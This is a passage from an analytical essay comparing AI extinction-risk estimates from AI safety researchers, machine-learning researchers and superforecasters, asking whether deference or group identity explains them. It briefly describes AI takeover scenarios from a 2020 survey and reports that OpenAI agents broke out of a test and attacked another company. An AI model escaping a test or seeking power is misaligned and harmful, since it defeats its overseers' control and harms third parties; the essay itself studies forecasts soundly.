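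An employee of 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, gave a less exact account. They put the risk this century at around 5% and said their all-things-considered view already partly reflected worries about groupthink in the Bay Area.

These examples show that deference doesn't always inflate a community's estimates, but not that it usually lowers them. Hinton and Alexander started with high estimates and listened to people whose estimates were lower. Someone who starts at 2% and takes a job where most of her colleagues say 20% will move up if she defers to them. One person who replied to Clarke described something like this. He had read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015 and thought the case for dangerous AI made sense, but he was mostly deferring to Yudkowsky, who had struck him as much smarter than himself.

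### Keeping two numbers

People can defer without misleading one another if they share both their independent estimates and the ones they adjusted after hearing from others. Averaging only the adjusted estimates gives too much weight to the people others deferred to. A listener who also has the independent estimates can average those instead, while each person still acts on their adjusted estimate.

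Giving two numbers, a personal impression and a figure adjusted for other people's opinions, also prevents circular updating. Hinton's public figure depends on his acquaintances' opinions, and some of them have probably adjusted their own figures after hearing his. If he later revises his figure because theirs have changed, he may be partly responding to his own earlier opinion. If experts record their impressions separately, everyone can start again from those instead of from the latest adjusted figures.

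Keeping two numbers doesn't remove mistakes that come from a shared source, and it takes some discipline. A commenter on Clarke's post warned that the two kinds of belief "bleed into each other over time". A person who has said 15% for three years may no longer know what she would have thought without her colleagues.

There isn't much sign that people separate their independent impressions from their all-things-considered views. One public list of p(doom) figures has 39 names, and it gives both only for Hinton. Most of the others gave a number without saying which kind it was. A reader who averaged the list would be mixing the two kinds without knowing how many there were of each.

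The 2022 survey couldn't show how much people change their estimates when they defer, because respondents reported only whom they deferred to. A commenter on Clarke's post suggested a better test. Researchers would ask people for a probability, show them another person's estimate, and then ask again. They would vary whether the other person was an expert in the field, a professor in another field or a layperson. The commenter thought the test wouldn't be difficult or expensive to run.

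## Do the estimates show the pattern that copying would leave?

If concerned experts mostly took their p(doom) from one another, their estimates should lie close together, and many should exactly match well-known ones such as Toby Ord's one in ten. People outside the community, who had nobody there to copy, should give low estimates. And when a leading member changes her estimate, the others should soon change theirs in the same direction.

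Finding all this wouldn't prove copying, because estimates also converge when everyone has read the same good evidence. But the copying explanation becomes doubtful if its predictions fail.

### What copying looks like in numbers

Detecting copying requires some idea of how much independent answers would differ. Laboratories that measure a physical constant normally provide this by reporting how large their own errors are likely to be. If ten laboratories each had a typical error of 1%, independent results would usually span about 3% from lowest to highest. If all ten fell within half a per cent of one another, the odds against that happening by chance would be several hundred thousand to one. The laboratories would have either overstated their errors or nudged their results towards a value they already knew.

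The errors in extinction forecasts aren't known, but one group's forecasts can be compared with another's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares 241 AI language models with 1,321 AI researchers. Each model estimated the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment in five runs, which the study averaged. The models' estimates clustered at 10%, far more tightly than the researchers' did. The study concludes that the models' answers are not independent judgments. They probably reflect the text the models learned from, which includes published polls of experts, and the choices developers made when aligning them.

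This case is unusually clear because companies train their models on much of the same text, but it's still hard to say exactly what the models copied. The median in the comparison poll of researchers was 5%, so the models weren't simply repeating it.

### How far apart the insiders are

Two surveys asked people inside the AI safety community for their estimates, and neither found anything like the models' agreement.

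Sam Clarke, who later studied deference on AI timelines, ran the earlier survey with two colleagues in August 2020. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*). They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause, with a sixth option for anything else. In the best-known scenario, named after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world. In another, AI systems learn to seek influence, and in a third, they pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. The last two were war and deliberate misuse.

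The medians for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, but respondents disagreed a great deal. A quarter of them gave the *Superintelligence* scenario 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario got 70% or higher from at least one respondent. Answers were on average 9 to 18 percentage points away from the mean, depending on the scenario. If respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different scenario, the average distance would have been about 28 points.

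These answers concern how a catastrophe would happen, not whether it will. The survey is consistent with two readings. A critic could say that people who agree on a conclusion but not on the reasons probably adopted the conclusion before the reasons. A defender could answer that several separate routes to disaster make the conclusion stronger.

Clarke and his colleagues also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. The median was 10% and the mean 23%. Since half the respondents gave 10% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 36%.

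After complaining about the 80,000 Hours range, Rob Bensinger ran his own survey in May 2021. He sent it to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%. One respondent gave 2% and another 96%.

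His other question was about the risk from too little technical safety research. He had expected 80% of the safety and strategy researchers at the five leading organisations he named to give more than 10%, but only 11 of the 19 who replied (58%) did. He had overestimated how much his colleagues agreed with him, and strong proponents of AI risk made the same mistake in the XPT.

His results are more compatible with copying within a single workplace. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a median of 70%, compared with 26% for those who named another employer. Five people are too few to tell whether MIRI's staff influenced one another or the institute attracts people who already agree with its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

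The two surveys took place nine months apart and drew on overlapping groups, but the median was 10% in Clarke's and 30% in Bensinger's, even though Clarke's question covered misuse as well as accidents. Differences in the respondents and the answer format may partly explain the gap. Bensinger's survey had a larger share of MIRI staff and let people write any number, while Clarke's offered a list of answers with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Someone who had memorised a community figure would probably have given it in either survey, but many of Bensinger's respondents described their numbers as uncertain or unstable.

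The XPT's individual forecasts show a wide spread too. Two of the 29 AI experts gave very low probabilities of extinction by 2100. The other 27 ranged from about one in 1,000 to near certainty, spread fairly evenly on a scale where each step multiplies the probability by ten. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, leaving out those who answered exactly zero. Most of that ratio comes from differences among very small probabilities. By a standard measure of spread on the same scale, again leaving out the zeros, the AI experts disagreed about as much as the superforecasters did.

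How closely a group's estimates appear to agree depends on the scale used to compare them. Estimates of 0.001% and 0.1% differ by a factor of 100 but by only about a tenth of a percentage point, while estimates of 10% and 60% differ by a factor of six but by 50 points. A critic could therefore make the concerned experts look uniform by using ratios, or the superforecasters by using percentage points.

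The 15 generalists, who study long-run risks to humanity and so work in Ord's field, came closest to forming a cluster. Their estimates of AI extinction by 2100 covered only one or two powers of ten, with no real outliers, but they disagreed enormously about 2030. This fits copying quite well, since Ord and Joe Carlsmith had published figures for the next century and for 2070 but not for 2030. But the superforecasters also disagreed more about 2030 than about 2100, and their estimates for nuclear war showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. Nearer dates may simply lead to smaller probabilities, which people find harder to estimate precisely.

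If estimates vary widely, people can't all have copied the same number, but they may still have deferred in part. Suppose people's independent impressions run from 1% to 90%, and everyone moves halfway towards Ord's 10%, measured in log odds. The person at 1% moves to about 3%, and the person at 90% moves to 50%. A survey would still find wide disagreement, although everyone had given Ord's estimate half the weight. To measure how much deference had narrowed the range, researchers would need to know how wide it was at the start. Even then, they couldn't tell from the spread whether everyone relied on the same premise.

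So tight clustering, as a prediction about the community as a whole, fails.

### Bunching at 10%

The median in Clarke's survey was 10%, the same as Ord's figure, five months after Ord's book came out. 80,000 Hours had put 10% at the top of its range three years earlier. But 10% is also a round number, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but worth worrying about might choose it without having heard of Ord. A fair test would compare how many people say 10% with how many choose equally round figures that nobody made famous.

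Bensinger published his respondents' answers, which allows a crude check for copying. Nine people gave the same pair of answers to his two questions as someone else, and every shared answer was a multiple of 5%. Three answered 10% to both questions, and two more came very close. Four of these five worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as Ord did. People who had copied Ord would give answers like these, but so would colleagues who discussed the question and found the same reasons convincing. Most of the 44 respondents gave other answers.

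Famous estimates could also have influenced the XPT, because its organisers included earlier forecasts in the reading material. Of the seven forecasts listed for AI, four were 5% and one was Ord's one in ten. The AI experts' final median was 3%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that many others saw the estimates of Ord and Carlsmith as the "doomer" opinion and did not want to go above them. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had imitated Carlsmith's calculation with their own numbers. If they were right, the famous estimates lowered some of the forecasts. The superforecasters had the same list and gave estimates far below nearly everything on it, so people can read a figure without adopting it.

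One respondent to the 2020 survey described feeling the same pressure. They felt odd giving 65% to things they expected many reputable people in EA to put at 10%. They gave their real estimate anyway, partly because they thought the survey was anonymous. Someone a little less willing to seem strange, or speaking in public, might have given a lower number.

The figures that circulated in autumn 2026 seem to show much stronger bunching. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) cites a post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic for an estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. According to the Czech site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*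 (2025) records an earlier estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation.

But "more than 10%" is a threshold, so someone whose estimate is 12% and someone whose estimate is 60% can both say it. It also suits public statements, because the speaker can sound alarmed without having to defend a particular number. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was more specific in the same set of interviews as Nanda, and compared the odds to a coin toss. We can therefore infer little about how closely people agree in private from public statements that cluster at 10%.

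The estimates show some bunching, and in a few cases it looks like copying. No published test distinguishes copying from a preference for round numbers.

### What people outside the community say

The largest group of outsiders to give estimates is the machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts has surveyed four times since 2016. Researchers qualify by publishing at leading conferences or in leading journals, regardless of their views on risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. One version of the extinction question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Depending on the question about very bad outcomes, between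 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, though it had collected the answers in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to the percentiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

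The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points, so opinion changed much less than the doubling suggests. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If two dozen of those who did had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. When many people choose between a few round numbers, a small shift in their answers can move the median from one number to the next.

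The following table compares these results with those from inside the community. It includes a survey of leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, taken before a 2026 summit. In that survey, 59 people agreed to share their answers.

| Group | Date of survey | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance researchers | August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
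| People working on long-term AI risk | May 2021 | Drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| Leaders in existential risk and AI safety | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% | 16% |
| Machine-learning researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 10% | 18% |

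The rows don't show a trend, because the events differ and the 2026 question, as worded, covers every cause. But insiders' medians are only a few times higher than outsiders'. Machine-learning researchers in 2024 gave the same median as safety researchers in 2020. It was also higher than the 3% from the XPT's AI experts, many of whom may have had ties to EA, though the XPT question covered only extinction by a set date.

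The XPT also polled the general public, whose median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. This is close to the AI experts' figure, but hard to interpret. When the organisers asked the public about extinction from all causes, the median was 5%. When they asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave examples of very unlikely events, it fell to less than one in ten million. If the format affects machine-learning researchers even a fraction as much, their 10% may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

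People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it, and with a response rate of about 10%, this could have skewed the results considerably. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else. The median for the whole field would then be between 1% and 10%, but about 26% of researchers would still put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 51% of respondents.

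The bias from people dropping out of the 2023 survey or skipping questions is too small to matter. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% got to the end. AI Impacts' *FAQ* calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the people who dropped out or skipped a question were exactly the least concerned. That calculation doesn't cover people who never began. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined to take part because many of them were asked from the point of view of people who fear extinction. If many sceptics reacted as he did, the medians are too high.

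Other biases might have the opposite effect. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in the latest survey, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could raise or lower the estimates, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful may see it as either more promising or more dangerous.

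Estimates can be much higher when the people surveyed are those who sought out the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of the AI Impacts question from people who had come to an event at Harvard to hear about existential risk from AI. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5% and their median was in the 40–60% band, far higher than in most surveys of people who work on the problem. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

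The machine-learning researchers are not perfect outsiders, either. They may have read the same essays as the insiders, or seen the earlier AI Impacts medians in the news. Field's survey gives some reason to doubt that they knew the arguments in detail, but they could have picked up a number from a headline without learning the argument for it. Stating a risk of 10% also doesn't mean that someone thinks about the risk much. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

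Even with these allowances, the simple prediction that outsiders would give low estimates fails. Community membership may help explain why insiders say 25% instead of 10%, but it can't easily explain why three quarters of the machine-learning researchers who replied gave at least 1%, when the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Part of that gap arises because the researchers' estimates cover disempowerment as well as extinction.

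### Whether they move together

Of these predictions, joint revision has the least evidence for or against it. The surveys above had different respondents each time, so they can't show who changed their mind or when.

Clarke's survey comes closest, because it asked respondents to look back. Of those who answered, 69% said that they had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. Most of them therefore moved in the same direction, but away from the scenario that had made the field famous and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had promoted. Some may have been following Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay *What failure looks like* supplied two of the alternative scenarios. Clarke and his colleagues suggest a less social explanation. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so adding a plausible new scenario lowers the probability of the old ones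 even if nobody finds them less convincing. Respondents were also relying on their memory of their earlier views.

September 2026 looked like a clear example of people moving together. Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic prompted a number of people there and at DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Christiano was among those who spoke out, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

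But these people changed what they said in public, and may not have changed their estimates. If senior researchers already held such fears privately, as Coxon claimed, his resignation may only have made it easier to voice them. Christiano's statement contains no number to compare with his earlier ones. Palisade Research, a non-profit, then published interviews with 12 current and former employees of the three companies. It found them through its own contacts, and acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed and that safety teams are over-represented.

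Everyone had also seen the same events. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company. If 50 researchers raised their estimates that summer, they may all have been reacting to the attack rather than copying one another. News like this moves estimates in the same direction whether or not people copy, so a shared rise after it doesn't show which explanation is right.

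A better test would use a moment when a leading person's estimate changed but nothing else did. One came in May 2022, when Carlsmith announced that his estimate had risen from 5% to above 10%. Researchers could have asked people in the field for their estimates the week before and the week after, and checked whether those who had read his note moved more than those who hadn't. Nobody seems to have run this test.

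### Two late converts

Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's views are the hardest to explain by copying, because both men were already eminent in machine learning when they began to warn of extinction.

The reason Bengio and Hinton have both stressed is how fast AI has improved. In a talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Bengio says researchers had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that it "might be just in a few years". Hinton also now expects it much sooner than he once did, and says people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves. Progress in AI is public evidence, and both men were better placed than most to judge it.

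A researcher's estimate of AI risk could rise sharply just because she expects human-level AI sooner. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a 40% chance that it would lead to catastrophe if it came. Her estimate for the decade is 4%. If a new model leads her to raise the first figure to 50%, her estimate rises to 20%, even though she thinks human-level AI would be no more dangerous than she did before.

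The community's arguments may have contributed to the 40%, though. Hinton says that there are countless ways an AI could get rid of people if it wanted to, and Bengio worries most about systems that act on their own. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been writing about both dangers for years. But Hinton and Bengio didn't necessarily get their views from them, and this worry is older than the community. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that the mathematician I. J. Good described a self-improving "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and that his hopes for it depended on people being able to control it.

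Even if Hinton and Bengio heard the arguments before they changed their minds, this wouldn't show that they deferred to the people making them. Someone who hears an argument, finds it weak, and changes her mind ten years later when the technology arrives has tested it more than someone who believed it at once. If Hinton and Bengio changed their minds this way, they share a source with the community but also add something to it, much like Alvin Goldman's listener, who raises her own objections and finds that they fail.

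Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are still only two people, chosen because they are famous and changed their minds. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and watched the same progress just as closely, has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity.

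## Do superforecasters have a group outlook of their own?

Superforecasters share a background as well as a good record. One research project picked them, taught many of them the same method, and put them in teams that pooled what they knew. That is enough to make their errors overlap. It doesn't show that they defend low estimates of AI risk out of loyalty to one another, and there is almost no direct evidence on whether they do.

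### How the Good Judgment Project made them

The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's forecasting competition four years in a row. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise them until the question closed. All volunteers needed a university degree. Most were American, and 83% were men.

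The researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of working. Some took a 45-minute course in probabilistic reasoning, which taught them to check how often similar things had happened, average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others shared news and reasons in online teams. At the end of the first year, the researchers took the five best forecasters from each of 12 experimental groups and put these 60 superforecasters in five teams of their own.

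Forecasters tried to minimise their Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities they gave and what happened. Someone who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. These were the average scores in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
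| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training lowered (improved) the scores of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork lowered those of untrained people by 17% to 38%. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) put the gain from training at 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Superforecasters' scores were 32% to 56% lower than those of ordinary trained teams.

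That last difference is harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the superforecasters for their accuracy. Talent, effort and good teammates could each explain part of it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams, and were more likely to share news and question their teammates. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

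The first 60 superforecasters can't owe their success to common training, because the researchers took equal numbers from each group, so 20 had had no training and only 15 had worked in teams. They also reached the top before any superforecaster culture existed. Selection could still have favoured people who think alike. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of 743 of the project's forecasters, found that the accurate ones tended to be more intelligent, more knowledgeable about politics and more open-minded. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, add that superforecasters tended to have a secular view of the world and treated their beliefs as propositions to test. These traits are a shared outlook of a sort, though they ought to make people less attached to a conclusion.

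They were a mixed group in other ways. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* mentions a plumber and a professor of mathematics. But the project grew into a company, Good Judgment, which sells forecasts under the superforecaster name, so some of them now share a professional identity and a reputation.

### How this could produce a shared belief

The project taught forecasters to start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A second course, on scenarios, also warned them against predicting too much change. They had good reason to keep using reference classes. AI Impacts reports that when forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, comparison with similar cases was the only principle associated with significantly better forecasts.

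No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a forecaster who begins with past technologies has a starting estimate near zero. A concerned expert might begin with what happened to other species when humans arrived, and get a much higher estimate. Forecasters couldn't learn from the course which of these comparisons to use for AI, so superforecasters who all picked past technologies would share any mistake in that choice.

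Starting from past cases hurts forecasters' scores most when something rare happens. In September 2011 the project asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started near 20%, about the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without a clash. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, equivalent to forecasting 15% throughout. This was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone, which corresponds to 19%. One question isn't enough to tell whether 15% was too low, and over many questions the trained teams did better.

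But results on those questions are weak evidence of how well anyone handles very small probabilities. IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The scoring rule also barely separates small numbers from one another. If an event really has a 3% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.38% will on average score only about 0.0014 worse than one who says 3%. In the 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate, so the finer distinctions carried information. But 0.38% and 3% both round to zero, so this result doesn't show that superforecasters can tell the two apart. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as a way to find out who is more accurate on which topics, but so far nobody has been able to score forecasts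 of AI extinction risk.

Discussion among the same people could add to the overlap, and the project came close to measuring this. Suppose ten people each reach 70% from different evidence. Their combined evidence supports more than 70%, so an analyst should raise the average. If all ten used the same evidence, she should leave the average unchanged. Mellers and colleagues found that the average of many independent forecasters needed a large adjustment of this kind, the average of an ordinary team needed a smaller one, and the average of a superforecaster team needed none because its members had shared so much information.

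This is better evidence of dependence than anyone has for the concerned experts. But it concerns information about political events, and people who share news about Syria don't necessarily share a mistake about AI. It also comes from teams that worked together, whereas the XPT's superforecasters started with private forecasts.

The same researchers traced more than half of the accuracy gained from training, teamwork and elite teams to less noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. They had expected the training to work mainly by reducing bias. People whose judgments are less noisy agree more closely, even if they share a bias.

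Concern for their reputations may also keep superforecasters' estimates low. A superforecaster who announces a 30% risk of extinction could immediately look foolish to colleagues and clients. If she says 0.4% and the true risk is 10%, she will probably never find out, whereas a similar underestimate about an election or a border clash would damage her reputation within months.

### Telling a method from an identity

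People share a method if they take the same steps on any question and accept the resulting answer. They have a group identity, as meant here, if they treat the answer as a mark of membership and would defend it even when their method led to a different one. A shared method can mislead everyone who uses it, but new facts should change their minds. People defending an identity would look for ways to dismiss those facts, especially when they came from the other side.

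In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander estimates from centuries of natural plagues that there is about a 20% chance of another severe one by 2100. In the XPT, the superforecasters said 4% and the experts said 8%. Medicine has improved, which is a reason to go below the historical rate, and Alexander thinks both answers are reasonable. The superforecasters allowed for more improvement than the experts did, which could reflect either a tendency to play down disasters or a high opinion of modern medicine.

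The training also taught forecasters to average the estimates of expert panels. If the superforecasters had done this mechanically, the earlier forecasts in the XPT's reading material would have raised their estimates. But a forecaster who suspected that those figures all came from one community would have been right to discount them, so the superforecasters' low estimates don't show loyalty either.

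A superforecaster interviewed by AI Impacts said that people on the superforecasters' forums commonly appoint a "red team" to argue against the apparent consensus. If the practice is as common as he says, it is some evidence that the group isn't trying to protect its conclusions. Some sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did rely on the judgment of fellow superforecasters, but they may just have been deferring to people with a good record.

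An experiment could separate the two explanations better. Researchers could show superforecasters the same argument for high risk, telling half of them that a fellow superforecaster wrote it and half that an AI safety researcher did. Some difference between the two groups' responses would be reasonable, because a good forecasting record justifies some trust. A large difference would be suspicious if readers could check the argument themselves. Researchers could also ask for one private forecast and one that colleagues would see.

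Researchers could also use the project's records to compare people who barely made the top 2% with people who barely missed it, as with applicants to MATS. If those who got in now gave much lower estimates of AI extinction risk, belonging to the group would be the likely cause, either through pressure or through what members learned from each other. Nobody seems to have published any of these tests, so the claim that superforecasters defend scepticism as part of their identity rests on impressions.

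### What McCluskey saw

The most detailed of those impressions comes from Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who couldn't get his colleagues to examine his reasons for disagreeing that AI progress was hype. He thought he understood how they had reached that view. Someone who follows AI through headlines, he wrote, will have seen 75 years of exaggeration in which AI was always about 30 years away. In his account, sceptics also remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts predicted, and presumed that whoever predicts the biggest effects from a new technology is usually wrong.

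This is reasoning from a reference class, and it's what a shared method would produce. McCluskey describes people who hadn't looked closely, and he mentions no pressure to conform. At least one doubter was open to argument on a specific point. McCluskey had his main success with a participant who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, the participant began to think the problem might be solvable.

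The tournament also made persuasion difficult. It had 59 questions, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned to them. McCluskey would rather have spent the time on when AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would overtake people. He had come unprepared, and in 2022 he had little evidence that he could put into words, so he was partly responsible for his colleagues' failure to engage. Another participant complained instead that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface knowledge of machine learning and hadn't dealt with the serious criticism of their views.

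Doubts about AI progress explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimates. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement was over how powerful AI would be this century. Measured in ratios, the rise covers a little under half the distance to the AI experts' 3%, which is close to his guess. But the experts would presumably have raised their figure too under the same assumption, so the true share could be smaller.

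### Skilled forecasters with other ties

If forecasting skill alone led people to low estimates, skilled forecasters from other circles should give low estimates too. But Samotsvety, a small forecasting team with many ties to EA, gives high ones, and its members have done well in competitions. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions one tournament in which a team that included Samotsvety member Misha Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than that of a team of supposed top forecasters. Yagudin helped write the article, but he was comparing published scores.

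Another member, Eli Lifland, published Samotsvety's forecasts about AI in September 2022. The group's combined forecast was a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. In 2023 Joe Carlsmith published the answers of 21 Good Judgment superforecasters who had reviewed his report and its premises. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 1%.

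The ratio of 25 to 1 exaggerates the disagreement, because Samotsvety's forecast covers 30 more years. If its risk were spread evenly over time, 25% by 2100 would be about 16% by 2070. Samotsvety's figure also assumes that nothing else goes wrong first, which raises it a little. A takeover might not be permanent, though Carlsmith thought that permanent disempowerment would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe. A more direct comparison comes from Lifland, who recalled that when Samotsvety discussed Carlsmith's report, almost all its forecasters gave at least 5% to disempowerment by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. On similar questions, Samotsvety's figures were roughly five to sixteen times higher than Good Judgment's.

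Lifland also gave a separate figure of 14% by 2100 for members who hadn't been highly engaged in EA before they joined, or about 9% by 2070 if the risk is again spread evenly over time. So within the team, earlier involvement in EA went with higher estimates, but the figure for members without it was still far above 1%. These members had also spent time with teammates who were involved in EA, and several had since become more involved themselves. The team had no shared view, since individual forecasts ranged from 3% to above 90%.

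This evidence does not show whether being part of Samotsvety makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to join. Good Judgment's 1% estimate has the same ambiguity, because doubters may feel more comfortable among its superforecasters or may become more doubtful there.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a site open to anyone, fell in between. In summer 2022 its users put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6%, while the XPT's superforecasters gave 2.13% on a similar question. Alexander suspects that Metaculus's estimates of global catastrophe are high because the site is popular with people who already worry about existential risk.

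Some good forecasters, including Samotsvety's, have looked at AI risk and found it large, which weakens the common argument that good forecasters find it tiny. Ignorance is also a poor explanation for Good Judgment's 1%, because those 21 superforecasters had a long and careful case for concern in front of them.

### Why their caution may be sound

The habits a critic might call a group outlook are the ones that won the tournament. According to AI Impacts, the Good Judgment Project did 25% to 30% better than a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Discussion did not lead to groupthink on those questions. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, a study of forecasting teams, found that teams that reasoned explicitly about probabilities did especially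 well.

It is uncertain how far superforecasters' record carries over to AI. Political events become much harder to predict five or ten years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on the XPT's short-range questions. Mellers and colleagues warn in their 2023 article that history can look "deceptively calm" for events that follow a power law, in which most years are quiet and a few are disastrous. They were writing about when to push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, but the warning also applies to anyone who bases a forecast on a quiet past.

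Superforecasters can also doubt the case for AI extinction risk because it has many steps. If each of six steps in an argument has a 10% chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, the chance that all six are sound is only 53%. Philosophy is full of arguments that have plausible-seeming premises and convince the people who make them, but fail to persuade most other philosophers. A person who has seen many such arguments fail may give the next one less weight, whatever its conclusion and whoever makes it.

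Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk of extinction is 10% if the argument for it is sound and 0.1% if it isn't. One thinks such arguments hold up 10% of the time and the other thinks 30%, so their estimates are about 1.1% and 3.1%. These happen to be close to the 1% from Good Judgment's superforecasters and the 3% from the XPT's AI experts, though the two groups were forecasting different events. The forecasters can differ this much without any loyalty to a group. But a forecaster who doubts the argument only returns to her starting estimate, and the superforecasters' record on elections and border clashes can't show whether that should be 0.1% or 2%.

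## What moved each side when the two groups argued?

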